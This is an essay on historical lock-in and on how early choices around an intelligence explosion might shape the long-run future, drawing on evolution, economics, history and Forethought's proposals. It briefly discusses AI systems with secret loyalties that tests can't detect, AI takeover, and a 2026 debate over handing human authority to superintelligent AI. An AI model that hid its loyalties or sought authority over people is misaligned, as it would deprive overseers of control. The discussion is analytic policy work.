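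Conway Morris gives many examples of convergent evolution, such as sabre teeth, which evolved at least five times in separate groups of mammals. In *Evolution* (2010), he points out that bacteria and archaea, two major branches of microbes, independently evolved a rotating tail driven by a motor, and suggests that even microbes on other planets might be predictable.

But people notice such matches after the fact. To know how predictable sabre teeth were, we would have to count the animals that faced the same conditions and never evolved them, and hardly anyone knows that number. Blount and colleagues list counterexamples, designs that appeared only once, such as elephants, octopuses, chameleons and humans. New Zealand had no native land mammals except bats, and evolution there produced moas, kiwis, giant snails and flightless parrots rather than substitutes that looked like mammals elsewhere.

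The disagreement depends partly on what counts as the same outcome. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both find grubs inside wood and dig them out to eat, but the woodpecker uses a beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long, thin finger. Conway Morris can cite their shared way of life, and Gould can cite their different anatomy, which reflects what each animal's ancestors already had.

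Laboratory results show a similar pattern. In one experiment, researchers took bacteria from all twelve of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations and moved them from glucose to maltose, another sugar. Their fitness varied widely at first, but after 1,000 more generations they were about equally fit. Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 studies and found that fitness often converges, while traits and especially genes vary more. Lineages that have been separated for longer, or have lived in more different environments, are also less likely to converge.

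Convergence and dependence on history can occur together. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024) reports "extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency" in its full title. Separate populations can acquire the same mutations even though some are useful only after certain others have occurred.

If societies of AI systems evolve much as bacteria do, competition would make their abilities converge sooner than their values. This suggests that selection would determine their abilities in the long run, while history would determine much of the rest. Bacteria are a limited guide, however, because they can't foresee where evolution is taking them or agree to stop it.

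### Technologies that gain from being common

Many technologies become more useful as they spread. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and each purchase makes the chosen technology more valuable to later buyers.

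Suppose buyers choose between two technologies, A and B. Each buyer's natural preference is worth 10 units, and every earlier purchase of a technology adds 1 unit to its value. Once A leads by 11 purchases, even people who naturally prefer B buy A, and the lead can only grow. Because buyers arrive in random order, one technology will eventually gain such a lead, after 121 purchases on average. If earlier purchases added no value, both technologies would survive.

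Better technologies still have an advantage in this model. If 55% of buyers naturally prefer A, A wins about 90% of the time. But if each earlier purchase adds 4 units instead of 1, a lead of only 3 purchases decides the winner, and A wins just 65% of the time. Stronger feedback makes the outcome depend more on luck, as it did with the songs.

A bad outcome doesn't require bad luck. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with every ten purchases, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Everyone buys A because it is worth more at the time. After fifty purchases, A is worth 15 to the next buyer, but B would have been worth 19 if the first fifty buyers had chosen it instead.

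Someone who foresaw this could pay the first 20 buyers to choose B, at a total cost of about 63 units, and the rest would then choose it without a subsidy. After 50 people have bought A, getting the rest to choose B takes 37 subsidised purchases and costs about 207 units. This is a clear case for acting early, but only for someone who knows how fast B will improve. A subsidy based on a wrong forecast could lock in the worse technology.

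The most famous real example is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY layout of the 1870s won because typists learned the layout that offices had, and offices bought the layout that typists knew. A rival layout from the 1930s, Dvorak, seemed much faster. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days.

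Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious flaws in the Navy study and evidence that August Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the layout, had been involved in the study. A 1956 government study found no advantage in retraining typists to use the layout. They argued that nobody had shown that an inferior standard won, and that the owner of a much better one could profit by helping people switch.

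This objection weakens the claim that accidents often leave markets with large, avoidable losses. It doesn't show that QWERTY's early lead was unimportant, because luck can decide between two layouts that are about equally good. The argument about profit also applies poorly to values. If a society settles on bad values, those who lose most may be animals, future people or digital minds that own nothing, so nobody can profit by selling them a better arrangement.

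### Effects that last for centuries

Some early choices seem to have shaped places for centuries. Melissa Dell studied one in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish government made certain communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts on either side of the system's boundary. Households on the side that had supplied the workers now consume about 25% less, and children there are about 6 percentage points more likely to have stunted growth. Dell attributes part of the difference to landholding and roads.

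Beliefs may last even longer. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German towns whose inhabitants had attacked Jews during the Black Death, around 1349, were several times as likely to see such attacks in the 1920s. The link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration, which suggests that contact with outsiders helped erase it.

Morgan Kelly questions much of this research in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so they don't provide independent evidence. Suppose a study covers 200 districts in 20 regions of ten, and the historical cause is the same throughout each region. If whatever else affects the outcome has a correlation of 0.8 between districts in the same region, the 200 districts provide only as much information as

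200 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 24

independent ones. A result that seems to be four standard errors from zero, and so almost impossible by chance, is then only about 1.4 standard errors away, which is unremarkable.

Kelly checked more than two dozen studies from leading journals by replacing their historical causes with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map. The noise often explained the modern outcomes better than the real history did. A long list of statistically significant results is therefore much weaker evidence of lasting effects than it appears. The past may still have had an effect, and comparing places close to a boundary, as Dell did, removes some of the differences between regions. Researchers also have more reason to look for the origins of a difference that survived than of one that vanished, so even a list of sound results would exaggerate how often early choices last.

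### Constitutions and religions

Founders of states usually fail to make their work last. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimate that half of all national constitutions since 1789 have lasted no more than 19 years. If every constitution always had an even chance of surviving another 19 years, the chance of one lasting as long as the American one has would be about one in 5,700. The American constitution has therefore probably not survived by luck alone. It may have lasted partly because Americans can amend and reinterpret it.

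Much of what the US Constitution permits has changed completely, including slavery, but the states' equal representation in the Senate has barely changed since the small states insisted on it in 1787. The Constitution forbids taking it away from any state without that state's consent. Virginia then had about 13 times as many people as Delaware. California now has nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming, and each still has two senators. A rule can survive for centuries if those who benefit from it can veto any change, even after the conditions that produced it have gone.

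Religions have lasted much longer than constitutions. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 allowed German princes to choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories, and the pattern of their choices was still visible centuries later. But a lasting difference needn't have the effects people expect. *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation* (Cantoni, 2015) compared 272 German cities between 1300 and 1900 and found that Protestant cities grew no faster than Catholic ones. Religions also change what they teach. Medieval Christian authorities condemned lending money at interest, for example, but most churches now accept it. A religion's name and scriptures may therefore be easier to preserve than its influence on behaviour.

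### Why "permanent" regimes ended

China's first emperor expected his dynasty to rule for ten thousand generations, but it fell after 15 years. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* sorts the causes of such failures into foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technologies or ways of life, and rebellion.

Foreigners ended Hitler's regime by force. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when foreigners overthrew it with the help of the Aztecs' local enemies. Foreigners can also undermine a regime without using force. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people outside it were plainly richer and happier.

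New technology can help spread ideas that rulers dislike, as the printing press did with Protestantism. It can also change which values are useful, as farming probably did when it made people more accepting of hierarchy. Rebellions succeed either because soldiers and police join them or stand aside, or because the rebels are strong enough to defeat a loyal army.

Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer without ageing applies to a world in which the other threats to a ruler's power remain. For example, if rulers have a 7.1% chance each year of losing power for other reasons and a 2.9% chance of losing it through age, they rule for 10 years on average and would rule for 14 without ageing. If loyal AI armies and cheap surveillance removed nine-tenths of the other threats, rulers who age would last 28 years on average, and those who don't would last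 140. Ending ageing would then add 112 years instead of 4.

Removing one cause of change does little to prolong a regime, because other causes end it soon afterwards. Each cause can therefore look unimportant in the historical record, but removing nearly all of them could have a far larger effect than any past case suggests.

### What carries over to a world with AGI

Rulers who don't age, loyal AI soldiers, a world government and technological maturity could together remove most of the causes that ended past regimes. MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, adds that advanced technology could greatly reduce leaders' avoidable mistakes. The short lives of past regimes are therefore weak evidence that a regime with all these advantages would also fall. They are still good evidence about regimes with only some of these advantages, which may include every regime in the early stages of an intelligence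 explosion.

Some things become more useful as more people use them. This feedback doesn't depend on human lifespans, so it should also occur among AI systems. They will need shared standards for communicating, making contracts and checking one another, and whichever standards spread first may be hard to displace. AI systems might make as many choices in a day as a human market makes in decades, which would speed up both lock-in and self-correction. An early error would be most likely to last if the systems gave great weight to what others were already doing, or if someone suppressed the alternatives before they could catch up.

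The experiments also suggest that groups need some variety in what their members think or do to correct mistakes. Better songs recovered because some people still played them, and one dissenter was enough to stop most of Asch's subjects from going along with an obvious error. A single AI model that did most of the world's work could remove that variety without anyone banning it, because its millions of copies would overlook the same mistakes.

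Japan between the early seventeenth century and 1853 may be the closest historical parallel to a regime without outside rivals. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted foreign contact, kept the families of potential rebels as hostages and almost entirely suppressed the use of guns. Their rule was stable for over two centuries. Then an American fleet arrived, the government began to rearm, and within 15 years the regime had fallen. A world government would face no such outside threat, except from an extraterrestrial civilization. But discontent and debt had been growing inside Japan for decades, so the shoguns might eventually have fallen anyway.

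## What early steering needs in order to work

A deliberate early choice improves the long run only if four conditions hold. The outcome must still be open, the people acting must be able to shift it, the shift must last, and its direction must be good. A simple formula combines them:

expected gain = P(open) × shift × P(lasts) × difference × (2q − 1)

- P(open) is the chance that nothing has settled the outcome yet.
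- The shift is how far the action changes the probability of reaching one long-run state instead of another, if the outcome is open.
- P(lasts) is the chance that later events don't cancel the shift.
- The difference is how much more valuable the better state is.
- q is the chance that the people acting have correctly judged which state is better.

The last factor, 2q − 1, assumes that a wrong push does as much harm as a right one does good. If people push the right way with probability q and the wrong way with probability 1 − q, the average effect is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, times that of a right push.

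Suppose there is a 30% chance that the outcome is open, an action shifts the probability by one percentage point, and the shift has a 20% chance of lasting. If the people acting are certain of the direction, the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.0006 of the difference in value. If they are only 55% sure, it is 0.00006, a tenth as much. These figures are illustrative, but the tenfold drop doesn't depend on the first three numbers.

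If people have a 50% chance of pushing in the right direction, their expected gain is zero, however much influence they have. Below 50%, more influence and more durable results increase the expected harm. Better judgement makes the largest proportional difference when judgement is only slightly better than chance. Going from 55% to 60% doubles the expected gain, while going from 95% to 100% adds only about a ninth. Someone who can barely tell which way to push should probably study the question before seeking power.

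q must be higher if a wrong push does more harm than a right one does good. If it does three times as much, the last factor becomes q − 3(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 75%. This might apply to a choice that people could not undo if it were wrong but could still make later if it were right.

Each probability must also be estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. Suppose that in half of all possible worlds the outcome is still open but the effects of steering never last, while in the other half the effects would last but the outcome is already settled. Each condition holds half the time, yet steering never works. Institutions that are easy to change are also easy to change back, so the start of an intelligence explosion could be a little like this.

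Each rival view denies a different condition. If competition decides the outcome, nobody can shift it much. If reflection leads everyone to the same values, the possible outcomes hardly differ. If later events erase the effects of early steering, no shift lasts. Someone who gives each view some weight should lower their estimates of all three factors but has no reason to set any of them to zero.

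### Values, a process or a few bans

The most direct aim is to pick specific values, such as a list of rights or a conception of the good life, and make them permanent. People can write such values down and test whether an AI system upholds them, and locking them in early stops a rival from locking in worse ones. But the values have to be right the first time, because they can't be corrected later.

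In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill doubts that anyone can say now what an ideal society would look like. Since Plato's *Republic*, writers have designed perfect societies that now look dystopian, and MacAskill expects our descendants to see our utopias the same way. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. Robert Wiblin's summary of a later interview similarly argues against locking in today's best guesses, because they may contain errors that nobody can see yet.

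People could instead settle only the process for deciding what future to aim for. One version is the long reflection, in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then debates what a flourishing society would be. MacAskill uses the broader term "viatopia" for an intermediate stage from which society is likely to reach one of the best possible futures. Society could work towards this stage even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like, just as a teenager can get a good education before choosing a career.

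MacAskill contrasts viatopia with solving urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". He thinks that approach is not enough when many huge problems arrive at once, because people can't use it to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Viatopia would provide things useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, knowledge, low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid wars. It would also keep many futures possible, make people more likely to accept better arguments, and be hard to overturn.

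The main argument for fixing a process rather than a moral view is that the process doesn't have to be exactly right. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill points out that a somewhat mistaken way of reasoning about morality might correct itself, while a somewhat mistaken moral view is more likely to preserve itself. Fixing a process raises q, because people need to recognise good reasoning but don't need to know its conclusions.

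But a process also embeds values. Someone has to decide who takes part, including whether digital minds get votes. Someone has to decide which methods of persuasion are fair and how far people may edit their own minds while they reflect. The resulting procedure limits what later generations can correct. Americans eventually used the procedure for amending the US Constitution to end slavery, though only after a civil war, and that procedure still protects the equal representation of states in the Senate.

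Another problem with viatopia is that it is defined by whether it succeeds, so people could build a rich, peaceful and thoughtful society and still not know whether it was on track. Even sympathetic researchers expect reflection to fail often. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and MacAskill estimate the chance of avoiding major failures in reflection or in combining different people's values at about 35% to 55%. These estimates assume that people have avoided AI takeover, extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, and that enough of those in charge start with good values.

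A more modest aim is to rule out only the worst states, such as a permanent dictatorship or the creation of vast numbers of suffering minds. People who disagree about which future is best often agree that these are bad, so q is much higher. With q at 95%, the last factor in the formula is 0.9, compared with 0.1 at 55%. All else equal, ruling out the worst states is as good as fixing specific values even if it puts only a ninth as much value at stake.

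Banning only the worst outcomes may still leave most of the possible value unrealised if the best futures are far better than ordinary ones, as MacAskill and Moorhouse believe. Agreement on the bans also weakens as they become more specific. A ban on creating suffering minds needs a theory of which minds can suffer, and enforcing it everywhere might take the kind of global power that other bans are meant to prevent.

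These aims are compatible. The most defensible combination is probably a short list of lasting bans, a process that people can revise, and very few other permanent decisions. The bans would have to cover attempts to end the process, or whoever gained power first could abolish it.

### What the main proposals would do

In the 2025 essay, MacAskill lists many possible actions that address different conditions. He expects some to be misguided or even harmful.

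**Preventing seizures of power** keeps different long-run outcomes possible. MacAskill draws on work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who identify three dangers. AI systems might be loyal to a leader instead of an institution, they might have secret loyalties that tests can't detect, or a small group might have sole access to the best systems for strategy, hacking or weapons design. Developers could train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and could restrict even senior executives' access to them. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems would not compromise every weapon.

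It is fairly clear which way to steer on coups, since almost nobody wants someone else to stage one. The right direction is less clear for some related proposals. For example, speeding up AI development in democracies might stop autocracies from dominating, but it could also intensify an arms race and leave everyone less time.

Slowing the intelligence explosion would keep the outcome open for longer and give people time to improve their judgement. MacAskill thinks most leaders would want to slow it, because an economy that doubled every six months could threaten their own positions. Limits on software research would be hard to enforce, but limits on building power stations would be easier because rivals can see them. One country could pledge to build only a set number each year, keep the pledge, and wait for its rival to do the same. A leading country could also choose not to pool its companies'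 computing power once the explosion had begun, since pooling would quickly give the largest training runs about three times as much computing power.

The main advantage of **shaping AI character** is that a little effort can produce a large shift. A few developers choose how AI systems behave when millions of people, and perhaps heads of government, ask them for advice. The summary in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* describes this as a high-stakes source of influence that people have now and aren't using. MacAskill wants AI advisers that push back when a user's aims are narrow or selfish, as a good human adviser would. Ideally they would also be uncertain about morality and try to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be.

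MacAskill doubts that companies will build AIs that act on their own view of what is right, because companies prefer models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial. Such AIs may also be harder to correct, and their good dispositions may not last. Tice and colleagues showed that good dispositions from pretraining can survive one round of further training, but nobody has shown that they survive a long series of redesigns.

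Giving an AI good character could also limit the damage if people lose control of it. An AI that cared about humans even slightly might leave them the Earth and take resources elsewhere. MacAskill concedes that this argument has limited force, because developers who failed badly enough to allow a takeover would probably also have failed to give the AI good values.

**Space governance** is most promising for making a shift last, since the first division of distant resources could be permanent. MacAskill fears that, by default, whoever seizes these resources will keep them. A 2015 US law already lets American citizens and companies own what they extract from asteroids and the Moon. Toby Ord suggests adding a clause to new space laws or treaties that makes travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Few people would bother to oppose it today. Other rules could take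 effect only when an intelligence explosion begins, or when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

An early clause on dividing resources might have little effect, because a powerful country may ignore it once the resources are worth taking. It might also make the outcome worse, because it is unclear what a fair division would be, including whether future people and digital minds should have shares. Rules that delay the division therefore seem safer than rules that settle it.

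**Better collective decisions** would improve q. In most elections, people can vote for only one candidate. If 40% of voters favour A, 35% favour B and 25% favour C, A wins, even if all of C's supporters prefer B to A, which would mean that 60% of voters do. Under approval voting, people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so C's supporters could also vote for B. Such reforms are rare because a new voting method changes who has power. For the same reason, the method that new institutions first adopt may last.

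AI could also help people understand issues and test institutions in simulations before adopting them. MacAskill suggests an independent agency to rate how well AI models improve their users' judgement. He also suggests that donors pay for AI research on these questions as soon as it is good enough. He guesses that society is more likely to rely too little on AI advice than too much.

One of MacAskill's arguments is against spreading power. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five scores, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If different people determine the scores independently, the expected value is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. If a single ruler determines all five and gets the same score on each, the expected value is 1/6, more than five times as much. The average score is the same in both cases, but the single ruler is more likely to score high on all five at once.

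MacAskill finds this intriguing but would be very careful about acting on it, given how badly centralised power has worked in the past. The advantage also depends on how high the ruler's scores can go. If they range only from 0 to 0.72, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.36 and the expected value returns to about 1/32. MacAskill expects dictators to have worse characters than most people, so a fall of that size is plausible.

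### Whether to wait

The usual advice is to postpone irreversible choices, because people will know more later and may have much better advisers. If waiting ten years would raise q from 55% to 75%, the last factor in the formula would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, a fivefold gain. Waiting is then better unless the product of the other factors falls by more than 80%, which it might. For example, if the chance that the outcome is still open fell from 30% to 5%, the loss would slightly outweigh the gain.

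Temporary commitments are a compromise. People act now, but the law or institution lapses unless a later generation renews it. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution should expire after 19 years, which is about the median lifespan of national constitutions. MacAskill suggests that during an intelligence explosion, a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, since a year might bring far more change than it does now.

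An expiry date limits the damage if early steering is in the wrong direction, but it may end steering in a good direction too. It also gives everyone a reason to prepare for the renewal. Countries might spend huge resources to gain influence just before the deadline, and the strongest could then dictate the new terms.

### Deals that depend on ignorance

Some agreements are possible only while both sides are uncertain about the outcome. Insurance is one example, since nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse applies this to the United States and China. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

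Moorhouse assumes that both countries care about the order of magnitude of their resources, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth the same to each as a guaranteed

√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units

The deal gives each of them fifty times as much. The gain shrinks as one side pulls ahead. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, its gamble is worth about 4,000 units, so it would still accept an even split. At 95%, the gamble is worth about 6,300 and the leader would want more than half, and at 100% it has no reason to share.

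The result depends heavily on attitudes to risk. A country that valued every extra unit equally would consider the gamble worth 5,000.5 units and refuse an even split. Overconfidence could also prevent a deal. If each side were 95% sure of winning, each would demand about 6,300 of the 10,000 units.

These deals are hard to enforce, like any treaty between great powers, and Moorhouse considers them the most promising but the least tractable. Both sides could grow in step, so that neither could win by a single betrayal. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked somewhat like this, because limiting defences kept each side vulnerable to retaliation. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign when nobody knew what the continent was worth.

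Individuals could make similar deals. Someone who would be content with a comfortable life could trade part of a possible fortune for a guaranteed minimum. Someone who would care much more about doing good if moral truths exist could bet money that they do, with a trusted AI as the judge. But courts in most common-law countries would probably not enforce a promise to hand over a share of space resources that no one has yet distributed.

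People may also sign away things they don't understand. In the 1990s, Russia gave every citizen vouchers for shares in the nation's wealth. Most people, struggling with extreme inflation, sold them almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became enormously rich. Moorhouse suggests tests of understanding, a limit of perhaps 10% on the share of future resources that anyone can commit, and ways to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. These safeguards would matter even more if people could no longer earn back their losses by working.

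The replies to finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), which summarises the argument, propose quite different deals. One commenter would rather the two countries built a joint superintelligence than divided the universe into two camps that might threaten each other. Another answers that countries able to cooperate this well should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus that it is safe. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests fixing only general principles of exchange and trusting wiser people to work out fair terms later. This would keep the benefit of acting early while relying less on present judgement, but a country that is losing ground may not want to trust an interpretation it can't foresee.

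### How soon the explosion comes

The best use of effort also depends on how soon AI fully automates AI research. Taylor and MacAskill compare scenarios in which this happens by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. People often argue that the earliest date deserves the most attention, because the risk of AI takeover is higher and fewer people are prepared. Taylor and MacAskill reply that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be better. They each estimated the chance of a near-best future without a takeover, assuming for simplicity that avoiding a handful of major failures is enough to reach one.

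| Full automation of AI research | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 21% | 4.4% |
| By the end of 2035 | 27% | 6.8% |
| By the end of 2045 | 16% | 4.3% |

(Taylor's published figure for 2045 is 14%, but the factors behind it multiply to 16%.)

MacAskill and Taylor both consider 2035 the best case. An early explosion would probably be faster and give institutions less time to respond. A late one would make China more likely to gain a decisive advantage, and both think extreme concentration of power is much more likely if China gains one than if the United States does. Leaving aside how likely each scenario is, a researcher using MacAskill's numbers should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 54% more there than in the 2035 scenario. The threshold is 29% using Taylor's numbers.

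Taylor and MacAskill call most of their inputs guesses and say that the order could change if they repeated the exercise on another day. Their estimates also differ in level by about fourfold, mainly because Taylor is much more optimistic that people with good enough values will hold power. The structure of their argument is more useful than the estimates. Efforts to improve a future that humans control are wasted if AI takes over first, so they are more valuable where takeover is less likely. Taylor and MacAskill think takeover is less likely at later dates, and tentatively recommend that people doing this work plan for ten years or more.

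That advice is risky if progress keeps accelerating. A commenter on *Broad timelines* argues that work aimed at an early explosion usually remains useful if the explosion comes late, while the reverse is less often true. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that people at AI companies and in key government posts focus on very short timelines, and school students on longer ones. This makes sense even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is, because a student can do little by 2027.

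### The 2026 dispute over human control

Governments have begun to try steering of a kind. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would have four parts:

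- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham announced the plan for a global agreement in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). It had become more urgent by November, when he warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

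The compact would mainly help keep the outcome open. Its second and third parts could also improve judgement, because governments can't correct problems they don't know about. Whether it has any effect depends on who joins. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry split in September over calls for a coordinated slowdown.

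The principle of human control also doesn't specify which humans should have control. A dictator whose AI army obeyed every order would satisfy it, although Burnham adds that elected governments should shape AI's future. The word "always" also makes the principle a permanent commitment of the kind MacAskill warns against. If some AI systems eventually became wiser and more trustworthy than any government, a strict ban on giving them authority could make the future worse. People still have good reason to adopt the principle now, with a date for reviewing it, if they can't yet tell which systems deserve trust.

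AI leaders were arguing about this in the same month. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning over life-critical decisions to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, rejected any "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should keep agency over the future.

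Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a task such as designing a drug. Axios stood by its original article. In Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

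Altman's and Amodei's public positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. Both oppose handing over government to AI, and both run companies that automate more work every year. They haven't settled whether people can automate nearly every task and still govern. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason for doubt in their argument about gradual disempowerment, which is that institutions may stop serving people once they no longer need them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Voters could then keep all their legal powers without knowing how to use them.

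Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks much of the industry expects AI to take over running companies and governments. He calls this the "silent consensus", and in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, he discusses how people can keep control of their institutions. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If so, many of the people best placed to affect the outcome assume it is already settled, and that belief could make it more likely.

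The line between giving AI tasks and letting it govern would be easier to maintain if people could check whether it had been crossed. A law might list the decisions that officials may delegate to AI and require regular trials in which people make those decisions themselves. In such a trial, a city that had let AI run its power grid for ten years could find out whether its engineers could still run the grid without it.
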